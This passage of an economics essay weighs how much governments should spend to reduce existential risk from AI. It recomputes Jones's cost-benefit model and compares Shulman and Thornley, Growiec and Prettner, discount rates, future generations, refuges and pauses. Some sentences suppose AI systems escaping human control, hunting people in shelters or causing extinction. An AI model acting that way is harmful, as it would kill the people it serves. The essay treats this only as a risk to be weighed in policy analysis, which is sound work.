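Spending is lower than in the baseline both when money is less effective, because there is less reason to spend it, and when it is more effective, because less is needed. Lengthening the wait to twenty years lowers yearly spending from 15.8% to 10.2% of GDP but raises total spending to about two years' GDP.

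Since nobody knows the right parameters, Jones also runs 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk, for example, ranges from zero to 2%, and the share of it that spending can remove ranges from none to all. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Most of the runs with zero spending combine a low risk with ineffective spending. When the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending falls to 12.8%.

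### A mismatch in the units

The baseline result doesn't fit other figures in the same paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, and in the model this eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk. But Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at only 60% of one year's GDP. Two-thirds of that is 40%, so people would be paying about four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

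The likely cause is that the model mixes two units of time. When it calculates how much the spending reduces the risk, it adds up all ten years of spending. The income that people give up is also income for the whole ten-year period. But the model expresses the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes survival look ten times as valuable compared with income as it should. If we express both in ten-year units, the value of a person's remaining life falls from 135 to 13.5, and the baseline equation becomes:

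2^(10s) = 0.423 × (1 − s)²

The left-hand side is at least 1 and the right-hand side is never more than 0.423, so no amount of spending satisfies the equation. The best choice is then to spend nothing. This correction is not in Jones's paper, but anyone can check it against the paper's own figures. It changes the results as follows:

| Risk without any spending | Best share of GDP, as published | Best share of GDP, with matching units |
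|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | Not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% | Not reported | 15.8% |

Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. With matching units and no weight on future generations, none of the variations that Jones tries one at a time justifies any spending, though the case where spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk comes very close. By a rough calculation, the share of simulation runs in which optimal spending is zero would rise from a third to more than four-fifths. The figures come from a March 2025 working paper. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

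With the correction, the published conclusion requires either a higher risk or more effective spending than the baseline assumes. The correction doesn't restore the case for doing nothing. People who take the AI Impacts median of 10% as their estimate for the next decade should still conclude that spending 15.8% of GDP is right, although the survey question set no such deadline. If the risk is 1%, spending 1% of GDP for ten years would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by about 0.13 percentage points. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only 0.03 percentage points.

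Those assumptions are also rather pessimistic about small programmes. They imply that $10 billion would lower the risk by 0.11 in 100,000, about a fourteenth of the reduction that the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package needs to break even on their cautious inputs. But the first few billion dollars would probably do more good per dollar than a programme costing a year's GDP, because funders can start with the most promising work.

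Lashkari rewrites Jones's condition in dollars, which avoids the mismatch. With a 1% risk and a $10 million value of life, each person should spend η × $100,000. At Jones's low value for η of 0.01, this is $1,000. Treated as a ten-year total, it comes to $100 per person per year, or about $34 billion a year for the United States, roughly 0.1% of GDP. In his slides, Jones regards spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, as straightforward to justify. At the same value of life, ten years of spending at that rate would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to break even, or 0.04 after allowing for ageing and the 1% discount rate.

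### Why the discount rate matters so little

Changing only the discount rate in Jones's equation, and otherwise leaving it as he published it, gives these results:

| Discount rate | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 3% | About 13.7% |
| 7% | About 9.6% |

Jones reports only the result for a 1% discount rate; the other two are new solutions of his equation. If the units matched, all three would apply to an initial risk of 10% rather than 1%, but raising the discount rate from 1% to 7% would still lower the recommended spending by about two-fifths.

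Raising the discount rate has a small effect because the benefits come soon. A benefit ten years away keeps 91% of its value at a 1% rate and 51% at 7%. For a benefit a century away, raising the rate from 1% to 7% removes more than 99% of the value it has at 1%. The higher rate also doesn't reduce the value of survivors' later years, because the $10 million already reflects how people weigh those years against the present.

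Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test on their cautious inputs at any discount rate below about 12%, or below about 10% if only people now alive count. Both limits are above the standard rates in the United States and Britain today. The disputes over pure time preference and the growth term therefore have little effect on whether the present generation should protect itself against a danger in the next ten years. They matter more if the danger is further off. Saving the same 181,500 lives forty years from now would be worth $575 billion today at a 2% discount rate, but only $85 billion at 7%.

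### What is being spent

Shulman and Thornley put spending on the risk of a global AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year. Ord's estimate for 2020 was $10–50 million. Both figures are now out of date, because several philanthropic funders have grown quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, a philanthropic adviser, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024, and that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million this year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, and roughly $29 million of that (86%) went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The fund plans to give $20–40 million in its current round.

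These amounts are hard to add up. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that a single research group received that much in commitments during 2025, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund was among its supporters, so adding the group's total to the fund's would count some money twice. AI companies also do their own safety research, which is hard to separate from their work on making products reliable. Total funding outside the companies is probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

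Clearly labelled public funding is often much smaller. Canada's research organisation CIFAR committed $1 million to a British-led international programme on AI alignment (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The four projects it supports will each receive up to $165,000 a year. The US National Science Foundation has granted $20 million for AI safety research. In September 2025, Judith Chevalier noted in *Existential AI risk* that American budgets for 2026 reduced spending on AI risk but maintained the programme that protects the Earth from asteroids.

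If total spending is around $300 million a year, the $1 billion in Shulman and Thornley's package would roughly quadruple it, and the 1% of GDP that Jones recommends would multiply it by about a thousand. Jones told Gilson that the right number "is way bigger than anything we're spending now", which could be true of either amount.

### Can money buy that much safety?

Jones's model assumes that more spending always lowers the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum discussion of his paper, doubts this. (Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000.) Many people working on AI safety accuse others in the field of increasing the danger, for example through badly planned interventions. The commenter worries that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing.

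Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 10 in 100,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it lowers the risk by 2 in 100,000, which is just enough to pass a cost-benefit test on the cautious inputs even if only living Americans count. If the odds were 55 to 45, the average reduction would be 1 in 100,000 and the programme would fail. A funder can improve these odds by starting small, stopping what doesn't work and increasing budgets gradually, but the danger may arrive within ten years, which limits the time for doing so.

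Research spending is also limited by the supply of researchers. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, $310 billion would pay for 620,000 of them, far more than anyone could train and supervise within a few years. A budget of $1 billion a year would employ 2,000, a much more plausible expansion. Jones's formula includes diminishing returns, because each further year's GDP spent removes less risk than the last, but it doesn't limit how fast spending can grow. Large sums could instead go to computing power for safety tests, for example, or better defences against engineered viruses.

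Lashkari questions whether safety spending is a separate choice. Most proposals for reducing catastrophic AI risk also affect how AI companies develop their systems. If a safety rule delays a useful product, its cost includes the lost benefits of that product, which are not in Jones's budget.

Lashkari also points out that society will learn more about the danger as AI develops. Spending can then wait for better information, and some early spending may be worthwhile mainly because it produces that information. He also suggests that people may dislike acting on probabilities they don't trust. One way to model this is to judge each policy by the worst of the probabilities that seem plausible. This can favour more spending when only the size of the risk is uncertain, because the worst case is then the highest risk. But if the effectiveness of spending is uncertain as well, the worst case is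 a high risk that money can't reduce, and the best policy is to spend nothing.

Another objection in the same forum discussion is that money spent on AI could save more lives elsewhere. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell can save a life in a poor country for roughly $5,000, about a two-thousandth of the value Jones places on an American life. Counting people everywhere narrows the gap. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a global catastrophe saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, so Shulman and Thornley's package costs $80,000 per life, or $16,000 with the 0.5-point cut they prefer. The charities still save a life for less. But cost-benefit analysis for a national government values safety by what its citizens would pay for their own, and the comparison with GiveWell would count equally against American spending on road safety. The objection is stronger for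 a philanthropist, who can choose freely between AI research and malaria nets, than for a transport department.

### What governments pay to avoid extinction

Americans pay a lot to reduce ordinary risks, but they may not be willing to pay as much per life to prevent extinction. Chevalier tests this using spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that, without defences, an asteroid would have about a 2.4 in a million chance per year of devastating the United States. She guesses that the American programme, whose DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022, has halved this risk. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost of no more than $3 billion. For 340 million people, this comes to around $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use.

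Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, roughly in proportion to its lower VSL, and most other countries spend almost nothing. She offers two possible explanations for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough on such an unlikely danger. A 2023 survey supports the second explanation, since 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought the agency shouldn't do it. Voters would find it even harder to judge spending on AI, because scientists can calculate the path of an asteroid but disagree widely about the risk from AI.

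One weakness of her comparison, which she partly acknowledges, is that it treats what the government paid as a measure of what safety was worth. People often pay much less for something than they would have been willing to pay. The measure only works if more money would have bought proportionally more safety. If a few successful missions are enough to develop a reliable defence, a government that valued American lives at $7.5 million each would still have no reason to spend ten times as much.

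Governments sometimes spend on the scale Jones proposes. Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States devotes 0.6–1.2%, presumably of GDP, to preventing climate change, but he notes that climate trends and possible disasters are more predictable than those from AI. The Covid comparison is limited in a similar way, because the deaths were visible and the economic losses were well defined. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. By contrast, the benefits of preventing human extinction would not be confined to any one country.

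### Countries that act alone

The United States is unusual in having a large population, high incomes and a high VSL. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its transport department values a life at about a fifth of the American figure. The same cut in risk is therefore worth about one twenty-fifth as much in a British calculation. Even on Shulman and Thornley's preferred inputs, the $400 billion package would be worth about $320 billion to Britain, so it would fail a cost-benefit test if Britain had to pay for all of it. The AI part could still pass if it lowered the risk by at least about 16 in 100,000, or around 1.5% of the decade's AI risk at Ord's estimate. Smaller or poorer countries would find even that programme too expensive.

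Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost. They imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious inputs, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, too little to justify funding it alone, but a group of countries that split the cost could all gain. Such agreements are difficult to reach even when every country would benefit. If the case for a programme depends on one, standard cost-benefit analysis shows what governments ought to agree on, but a country deciding alone may still have good reason to refuse to fund it.

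The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes much of its success to an American cost-benefit analysis in which cutting those chemicals was worthwhile even if no other country did so, and more worthwhile if others joined. The same is true of the AI part of the package for the United States, provided that it lowers the risk by the required 1.5 in 100,000.

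A country's rivals may react to its efforts to reduce AI risk in ways that weren't a problem with asteroids. Chevalier expects some governments to rely on safety research paid for by others. Worse, if the United States restrains its own AI companies, countries that need the economic gains more urgently may take greater risks. Jones told Gilson that companies face the same problem, which he described as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company keeps racing because it thinks that slowing down won't stop the others and that it is probably more careful than they are. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. An American tax would make those who pay it bear some of the cost of the risk they create, but it could also push development abroad. An analyst should subtract any resulting increase in risk from the programme's Δp. If the programme lowers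 the risk by only a few parts in 100,000, a small reaction abroad could reverse the result.

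## What changes when future people are given weight

Jones's baseline counts only what living people would lose if AI killed everyone. To include later generations, Jones adds one term to the value of survival:

WF = NF × VF

NF is the number of future people who count, in units of today's population, and VF is the average value of one of their lives. Jones sets VF at 360 years of consumption, twice the value of a forty-year-old's remaining life, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead. He thinks this is conservative, since people in a world that survived advanced AI might be much richer and live longer. He sets NF at 1, so all future generations together count as only one more population the size of today's.

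Even this modest weight raises the best level of safety spending from 15.8% of GDP a year to 29.5%. In his 10 million simulations, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%. The share of runs in which people should spend at least 1% of GDP rises from 65.1% to 84.2%, and the share in which they should spend nothing falls from 33.1% to 15.0%.

With future people included, the baseline condition for the best share of GDP, s, becomes:

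2^(10s) = 0.0313 × (135 + 360 × NF) × (1 − s)²

The 135 is the value, in years of consumption, of a living person's remaining life when the danger arrives. Setting NF to 1 multiplies the value of survival by 3.7 but less than doubles spending.

### Turning a discount rate into a number of people

NF looks like a head count, but it also depends on how much the analyst discounts. Suppose the population stays constant and everyone lives for 80 years. Each year, the number of people born is then one-eightieth of the population. If the analyst discounts each new life by a small yearly rate r, counting from the date of the danger, the births add up to:

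NF ≈ 1 / (80 × r)

Jones's value of 1 therefore corresponds to a rate of 1.25% a year. NF is about 0.4 at a rate of 3% and 12.5 at Stern's 0.1%. An analyst who gives future people less than full moral weight would multiply the result by that weight, w, so an NF of 1 could also come from discounting at 0.1% and counting each future life as 8% of a present one.

The rate in this formula applies to lives rather than money. If the value of a life rises with income as the Ramsey rule implies, the growth term cancels, leaving pure time preference and the chance that humanity later dies out from some other cause. The closest official equivalent is the British Treasury's 1.5% rate for health and life, which gives an NF of about 0.8. Jones's "modest altruism" is therefore roughly what British officials would get if they counted people not yet born.

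Later extinction risk limits how large NF can be, even for someone who rejects pure time preference. A risk of 20% per century from all other causes is about 0.22% a year, which keeps NF below 6. An NF of 100 requires a total rate of 0.0125% a year, or a risk of little more than 1% per century. Growiec and Prettner describe the same effect in their paradox of doom. Anyone who uses a very large NF needs to believe that humanity will be fairly safe once it has survived AI.

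### How much more safety the weight buys

Jones reports results only for NF values of 0 and 1. The remaining rows come from solving his equation for larger values. The last two columns correct the mismatch in his units. In every case, the risk is 1% without spending, and spending can at most halve it.

| NF | Yearly rate on lives | Best share of GDP, as published | Remaining risk | Best share of GDP, matching units | Remaining risk |
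|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.25% | 29.5% | 0.56% | 5% | 0.86% |
| 12.5 | 0.1% | 51% | 0.51% | 29% | 0.57% |
| 100 | 0.0125% | 68% | 0.50% | 49% | 0.52% |

In the published version, people who care only about themselves already remove two-thirds of the risk that spending can remove. A society that counts a hundred future populations spends over four times as much as a selfish one, but lowers the risk by only another 0.16 percentage points because there is little left that spending can remove.

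With matching units, a selfish society spends nothing, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the weight on future people, NF, is above about 0.5, which corresponds to a discount rate on lives below about 2.4%. At an NF of 12.5, society removes 86% of the removable risk. How much the weight matters in this model therefore depends on whether the present generation would have paid for most of the available safety anyway.

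The initial risk matters for the same reason. If it is 10% instead of 1%, the corrected model gives the same spending shares as the published columns, but each remaining risk is ten times higher. The present generation would then cut the risk from 10% to 6.7%, and an NF of 1 would lower it to 5.6%. The extra 1.1 percentage points are a small part of the total reduction, but about eleven times what Shulman and Thornley cautiously expect from their entire $400 billion package.

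In both versions, the best budget rises much more slowly than the value of survival. With matching units, raising NF from 1 to 100 makes survival 73 times as valuable but increases the best budget only tenfold. Gordon and Loeb found a similar pattern in computer security in 2002. They showed that, under broad assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects, and often much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses their result to set a ceiling on budgets for controlling AI agents. Jones's formula leads to the same ceiling. With matching units, the best budget is 22% of the expected loss that money could prevent when NF is 1, but only 3% when NF is 100.

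### Would a longtermist government be much safer?

Shulman and Thornley use diminishing returns to argue that governments don't need to adopt longtermism. They compare two policies. One funds every measure against catastrophe that passes a standard cost-benefit test. The other, which they call a strong longtermist policy, starts from the premise that the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. They claim the cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist one.

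Shulman and Thornley argue in part that the two policies would mostly fund the same measures. Longtermists count AI safety research and pandemic prevention among the best ways to protect the distant future, and Shulman and Thornley think both are also cheap ways to save people alive now. A longtermist government would care less about nuclear war, because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale one this century at 5% but the chance that it becomes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. It would therefore move some money from nuclear measures to AI and pandemics, but Shulman and Thornley expect this to make little difference because the best AI and pandemic measures would already be funded.

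They also argue that safety measures reduce each other's value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Persuading researchers to work more safely might halve the chance of an outbreak, and better detection might halve the chance that an outbreak becomes catastrophic. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only a further 0.25.

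That is right for measures that work independently, but some measures depend on each other. Testing an AI system for dangerous abilities achieves little if nobody has the power to stop its release, and that power achieves little if nobody can tell which systems are dangerous. In such cases, putting one measure in place raises the return to the other. A government that funded only the measures that pass a cost-benefit test on their own could miss a valuable combination.

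Jones's model supports Shulman and Thornley's conclusion on its published numbers, but it isn't a good test of their reasoning. They believe that a few cheap measures provide most of the benefit and that returns then fall steeply. In Jones's formula, no measures are especially cheap, and society has to spend a year's GDP before the next dollar does half as much good as the first. Moving from an NF of 0 to 1 in the published version costs the United States about $42 trillion over ten years and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the same reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from their $400 billion package. If they are right about the package, the early returns are far better than Jones assumes, and a selfish government would buy safety that it would refuse under his corrected model.

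But steeply diminishing returns don't guarantee that the extra safety is small, because a longtermist government might spend far more than cost-benefit analysis recommends. Suppose the remaining risk falls by 7% each time spending doubles. The return on each dollar then drops quickly, but spending ten times the recommended amount would still remove 21% of the risk left at the recommended level, and spending a hundred times the recommended amount would remove 38%. Shulman and Thornley's claim holds only if returns fall faster than this or if much of the risk can't be reduced by spending. They don't estimate how quickly returns diminish, and nobody has data that would settle it for AI.

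International agreements would narrow the gap between the two policies, because more measures pass a cost-benefit test when countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give replacing fossil fuels as an example. Climate change adds to existential risk indirectly, for instance by making conflict between countries more likely, so a cost-benefit policy with good international cooperation would also do more to protect the future.

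Governments don't fund everything that passes the test, although the comparison assumes they do. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and that Covid-19 changed this surprisingly little. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 included about $2 billion in new spending. Congress dropped another $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when it turned President Biden's Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act. Yet the pandemic measures Shulman and Thornley discuss would be worth the money even if all they did was prevent some disasters on the scale of Covid.

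They blame this partly on people's difficulty in grasping the probability and size of a global catastrophe, and partly on incentives. A citizen who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the cost and receives a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians gain few votes from preventing a disaster that most voters don't expect. People who care about future generations may be willing to campaign anyway. So concern for the future could make a large practical difference by getting governments to fund measures that already pass a cost-benefit test, even if it didn't cause any more measures to pass.

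### What a planner for humanity would pay

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who cares about everyone who will ever live, with some discounting, and who has to decide whether to let an AI system take over the economy. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without the takeover. A takeover might raise that to 30%, but the AI system might also kill everyone.

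In the main case, with a discount rate of 3% and a θ of 1.5, the planner accepts the gamble only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The planner would also accept certain extinction in exchange for faster growth, as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is because, at 3%, people two centuries from now count for very little, even to a planner concerned with all of humanity.

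They also calculate how much the planner would pay to make the takeover safe, setting θ to 1, which makes the gains from growth more attractive and so should keep the payment down. The planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption at every discount rate and growth rate they try. They conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety.

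These payments are not directly comparable with Jones's spending levels. Jones asks how much to spend when each dollar removes a little of the risk and some of the risk can't be removed, whereas Growiec and Prettner ask what removing all the risk would be worth. The planner might be willing to pay 87.5% of consumption for complete safety and still be right to spend very little, if spending did little to reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner's figures show that the stakes are large, but not whether giving weight to future people would lead to much more safety.

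The discount rate only moderately affects how much the planner would pay to remove an immediate risk. With 30% growth, lowering the rate from 5% to 1% raises the payment for removing a 10% risk from 81% of consumption to 98%. The rate matters far more when the risk is distant. To avoid certain extinction a century after the takeover, the planner would pay 27% of consumption at a 5% rate, 92% at 3%, and nearly all of it at 1%.

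The results also depend heavily on how good the planner thinks life is today. The formulas measure wellbeing from a minimum level of consumption at which it is zero. The published numbers fit only if people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With θ at 1.5, this makes one year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or around $24 million for an American. Jones's $10 million value of life comes to about 4.5 years of consumption, or $250,000, for each remaining year. Recalculating the results with that lower value, which is much closer to what people actually pay for safety, gives:

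| Question, at a 3% discount rate and 30% growth | As published | With a year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of immediate extinction the planner accepts (θ = 1.5) | 0.28% | About 20% |
| Earliest date at which the planner accepts certain extinction (θ = 1.5) | 196 years | About 56 years |
| Share of consumption the planner pays to remove a 10% immediate risk (θ = 1) | 87.5% | About 77% |

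The planner's reluctance to gamble therefore comes mostly from an extremely high value of life rather than from concern for future people. When life today is already almost as good as it can get, faster growth adds almost nothing. The willingness to pay for safety depends much less on that extreme value. A planner who valued life as Americans do would still give up most of the world's consumption to eliminate a 10% risk, if such a trade were available.

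Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their results are very sensitive to θ. In the published numbers, lowering θ from 1.5 to 1 raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 0.28% to 45%. They also warn that θ, which measures how individuals smooth their own consumption over time, may be a poor guide to how much existential risk humanity should accept.

### Which measures change from fail to pass

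Whether the weight on future people matters for a measure depends on how its benefits are divided between people now alive and people not yet born. Some measures pass a cost-benefit test with no weight on future people, some need a small weight, and others need a large one. The examples below use Shulman and Thornley's figures of 330 million Americans and a VSL of $11.8 million, with no discounting before the catastrophe. On these inputs, reducing extinction risk by 1 in a million is worth $3.9 billion to living Americans. If NF is 1, future people add twice that, $7.8 billion.

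| Measure | Cost over ten years | Assumed cut in extinction risk | Benefit to living Americans | NF needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | $10bn | 2 in 100,000 | $78bn | 0 |
| Refuges for 10,000 people | $16.5bn | 2 in a million | $2.2bn | 0.9 |
| Paying a million researchers to leave a dangerous field | $5tn | 1 in 10,000 | $389bn | 5.9 |

Whether AI safety research passes a cost-benefit test depends mostly on its benefits to living people. With no weight on future people, the research breaks even if it lowers the risk by 2.6 in a million. With an NF of 1, it breaks even at 0.9 in a million. Giving future people weight therefore changes the result only for someone who estimates a reduction between those two numbers, and estimates of the reduction differ by far more than a factor of three.

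#### Refuges

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for measures that do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges, which are large, well-stocked shelters where a group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. They suggest that $1.65 billion a year, or $5 per American, would pay for extensive ones.

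Suppose the refuges have 10,000 places, all occupied by Americans who would otherwise die if a global catastrophe struck. Ord's estimates put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1.85% per decade, so the refuges save 185 lives in expectation. At $11.8 million each, those lives are worth about $2.2 billion, or 13 cents for every dollar spent, so a government that counted only living people would not build the refuges.

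The remaining $14.3 billion has to come from the chance that the people inside prevent human extinction. With an NF of 1, the refuges pass if they lower the risk of extinction by about 1.8 in a million. This means they would have to make the difference between extinction and recovery in one in 10,000 global catastrophes, which seems easy to believe. Even if they helped only against engineered pandemics, they would have to prevent about one in 1,700 of the existential catastrophes that Ord expects such pandemics to cause.

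Refuges would protect people less well against AI systems that had escaped human control than against a virus. A hostile AI system could look for people in a sealed shelter, which a virus doesn't do, and it would still be there when they came out. Refuges are therefore a reasonable protection if AI is a danger mainly because it helps people design pathogens, but they may add almost nothing if the main danger is loss of control.

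The calculation also leaves out recovery time. Ten thousand survivors would take many generations to reach today's population. If they need 500 years, the future that the refuges protect is much further off than the one that AI safety research protects. At a discount rate of 1.25% a year on lives, which normally gives an NF of 1, the delay reduces NF to less than 0.01. The refuges would then have to lower the risk of extinction by several hundred in a million, compared with only about 0.2 in a million at a discount rate of 0.1%.

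Refuges can therefore pass with a small weight on each future person, but only if that weight doesn't shrink much over the centuries. An analyst who counts each future life as a tenth of a present one and then discounts at 0.1% would probably approve them, while one who gives future people full moral weight but discounts at 1.25% probably would not. The two would give nearly the same answer for a measure that prevents the catastrophe altogether, with an NF of 1.25 in the first case and 1 in the second.

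#### Very costly restrictions

Some measures would lower existential risk slightly at a very high price. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a strong longtermist government might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even very small risks. It might build self-sustaining colonies underground or in remote places, whose residents would be permanently cut off from everyone else. It might also pay other countries to let the United States monitor their water for new pathogens. To pay for all this quickly, it would have to raise taxes on consumption and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and the arts.

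In the table's example, the government pays a million researchers $500,000 a year to leave a field that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction in the next decade. This costs about $1,500 per American each year. Even if it removed the entire risk, the benefit to living Americans would be worth less than a tenth of the cost. The programme passes a cost-benefit test only if NF is about 6 or more, which requires discounting future lives at no more than 0.2% a year.

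The weight on future people needed to justify such a restriction depends on the size of the danger. If the field had a 1% chance of causing extinction and the programme removed a fifth of that risk, the benefit to living Americans would be about $7.8 trillion, and the programme would pass a cost-benefit test without any weight on future people. The $5 trillion cost also includes only the salaries. If the researchers would otherwise have developed new medicines or made everyone richer, the public loses those benefits, which for advanced AI could be much larger than the payroll.

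## Slowing AI development: when the cost is a delayed benefit

A government that spends $10 billion on safety research gives up other goods worth that amount, while one that delays advanced AI by a year gives up whatever the AI would have produced in that time. If AI could cure most diseases, people it would have saved will also die during the delay.

Safety spending lowers the risk for everyone, so counting future people only adds to its benefits. Delaying AI, however, can set their interests against those of people now alive. The living miss out on growth and medicine, and some will die before the AI arrives. If humanity survives, people born a century from now will have the technology either way, so they gain from the lower risk and lose very little. Two analysts who agree on every probability can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a delay if they count different people.

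### Faster growth against a risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. It should continue as long as:

M × v < g

M is the yearly probability that the AI causes extinction, g is the growth it brings, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life at $250,000, and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. If M is 1% and g is 10%, the expected loss of life from each year of AI is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% growth, so the AI is worth running. But v rises as people get richer, and they should stop running the AI once v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature, θ.

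| θ | Years of AI growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With θ at 2, they switch the AI off after less than five years. Jones says he made up the 1% annual risk, and the results are very sensitive to it. At 2% a year, M × v is 12%, so society should never switch the AI on for any θ in the table.

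Neither the number of people nor the discount rate appears in the condition. Later generations would share in both the higher consumption and the loss from extinction, so counting more of them multiplies both sides equally. The weight on future people makes no difference here because the model doesn't include the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### Why longer lives make larger risks acceptable

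Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone as soon as society adopts it or is safe from then on. Let U₀ be total discounted wellbeing without AI and U₁ the total if AI succeeds. Society should adopt the AI if the risk of extinction is below:

1 − U₀/U₁

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite. It may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk society should accept.

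| θ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, double lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, double lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When θ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. If θ is 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, Americans already have six-sevenths of the maximum. Unlimited consumption would add only a sixth to their wellbeing, which isn't worth a large chance of losing all of it.

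The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Jones discounts wellbeing by 2% a year, and half of that comes from the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5% and makes the future a third more valuable, even if consumption never changes. This alone justifies a risk of up to 25% (1 − 1.5/2), and faster growth raises this limit slightly.

The studies that Lashkari cites suggest that θ is below 1, which counts against Jones's more cautious results. If θ were 0.5, wellbeing under permanent 10% growth would rise by 5% a year, faster than the 2% at which Jones discounts it, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. Jones prefers values above 1 partly because he finds a similar result, for log utility and infinite consumption, unappealing.

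Jones then lowers the discount rate to give the future more weight. With infinite consumption, unchanged lifespans and θ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The total discount is then 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable with AI as without it. Part of that increase comes from population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In another example, the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% in exchange.

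These figures compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. A planner who barely discounts would have a strong reason to wait for a safer system, because a fifty-year delay in getting longer lifespans is short compared with a future of many thousands of years.

### Adding a pause

Jones acknowledges that society might do better to wait until it can't reduce the risk any further, and then apply his cut-offs. A pause can be worthwhile even when the risk is already below the cut-off. Suppose θ is 2, AI brings 10% growth and doubles lifespans, and the risk is 20%. The cut-off is 29%, so adopting AI now is better than never adopting it. But waiting another year is better still if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.26 percentage points. Jones doesn't report this figure, which comes from adding a one-year delay to his model.

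*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes two earlier papers that consider waiting. Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model adds growth from sources other than AI, and allows pauses and investment to make AI safer. Binder's 2021 model compares the one-time risk of launching a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) with the other existential risks humanity faces until the system can protect it. In that model, humanity should wait as long as each further year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger percentage than the yearly risk from those other dangers.

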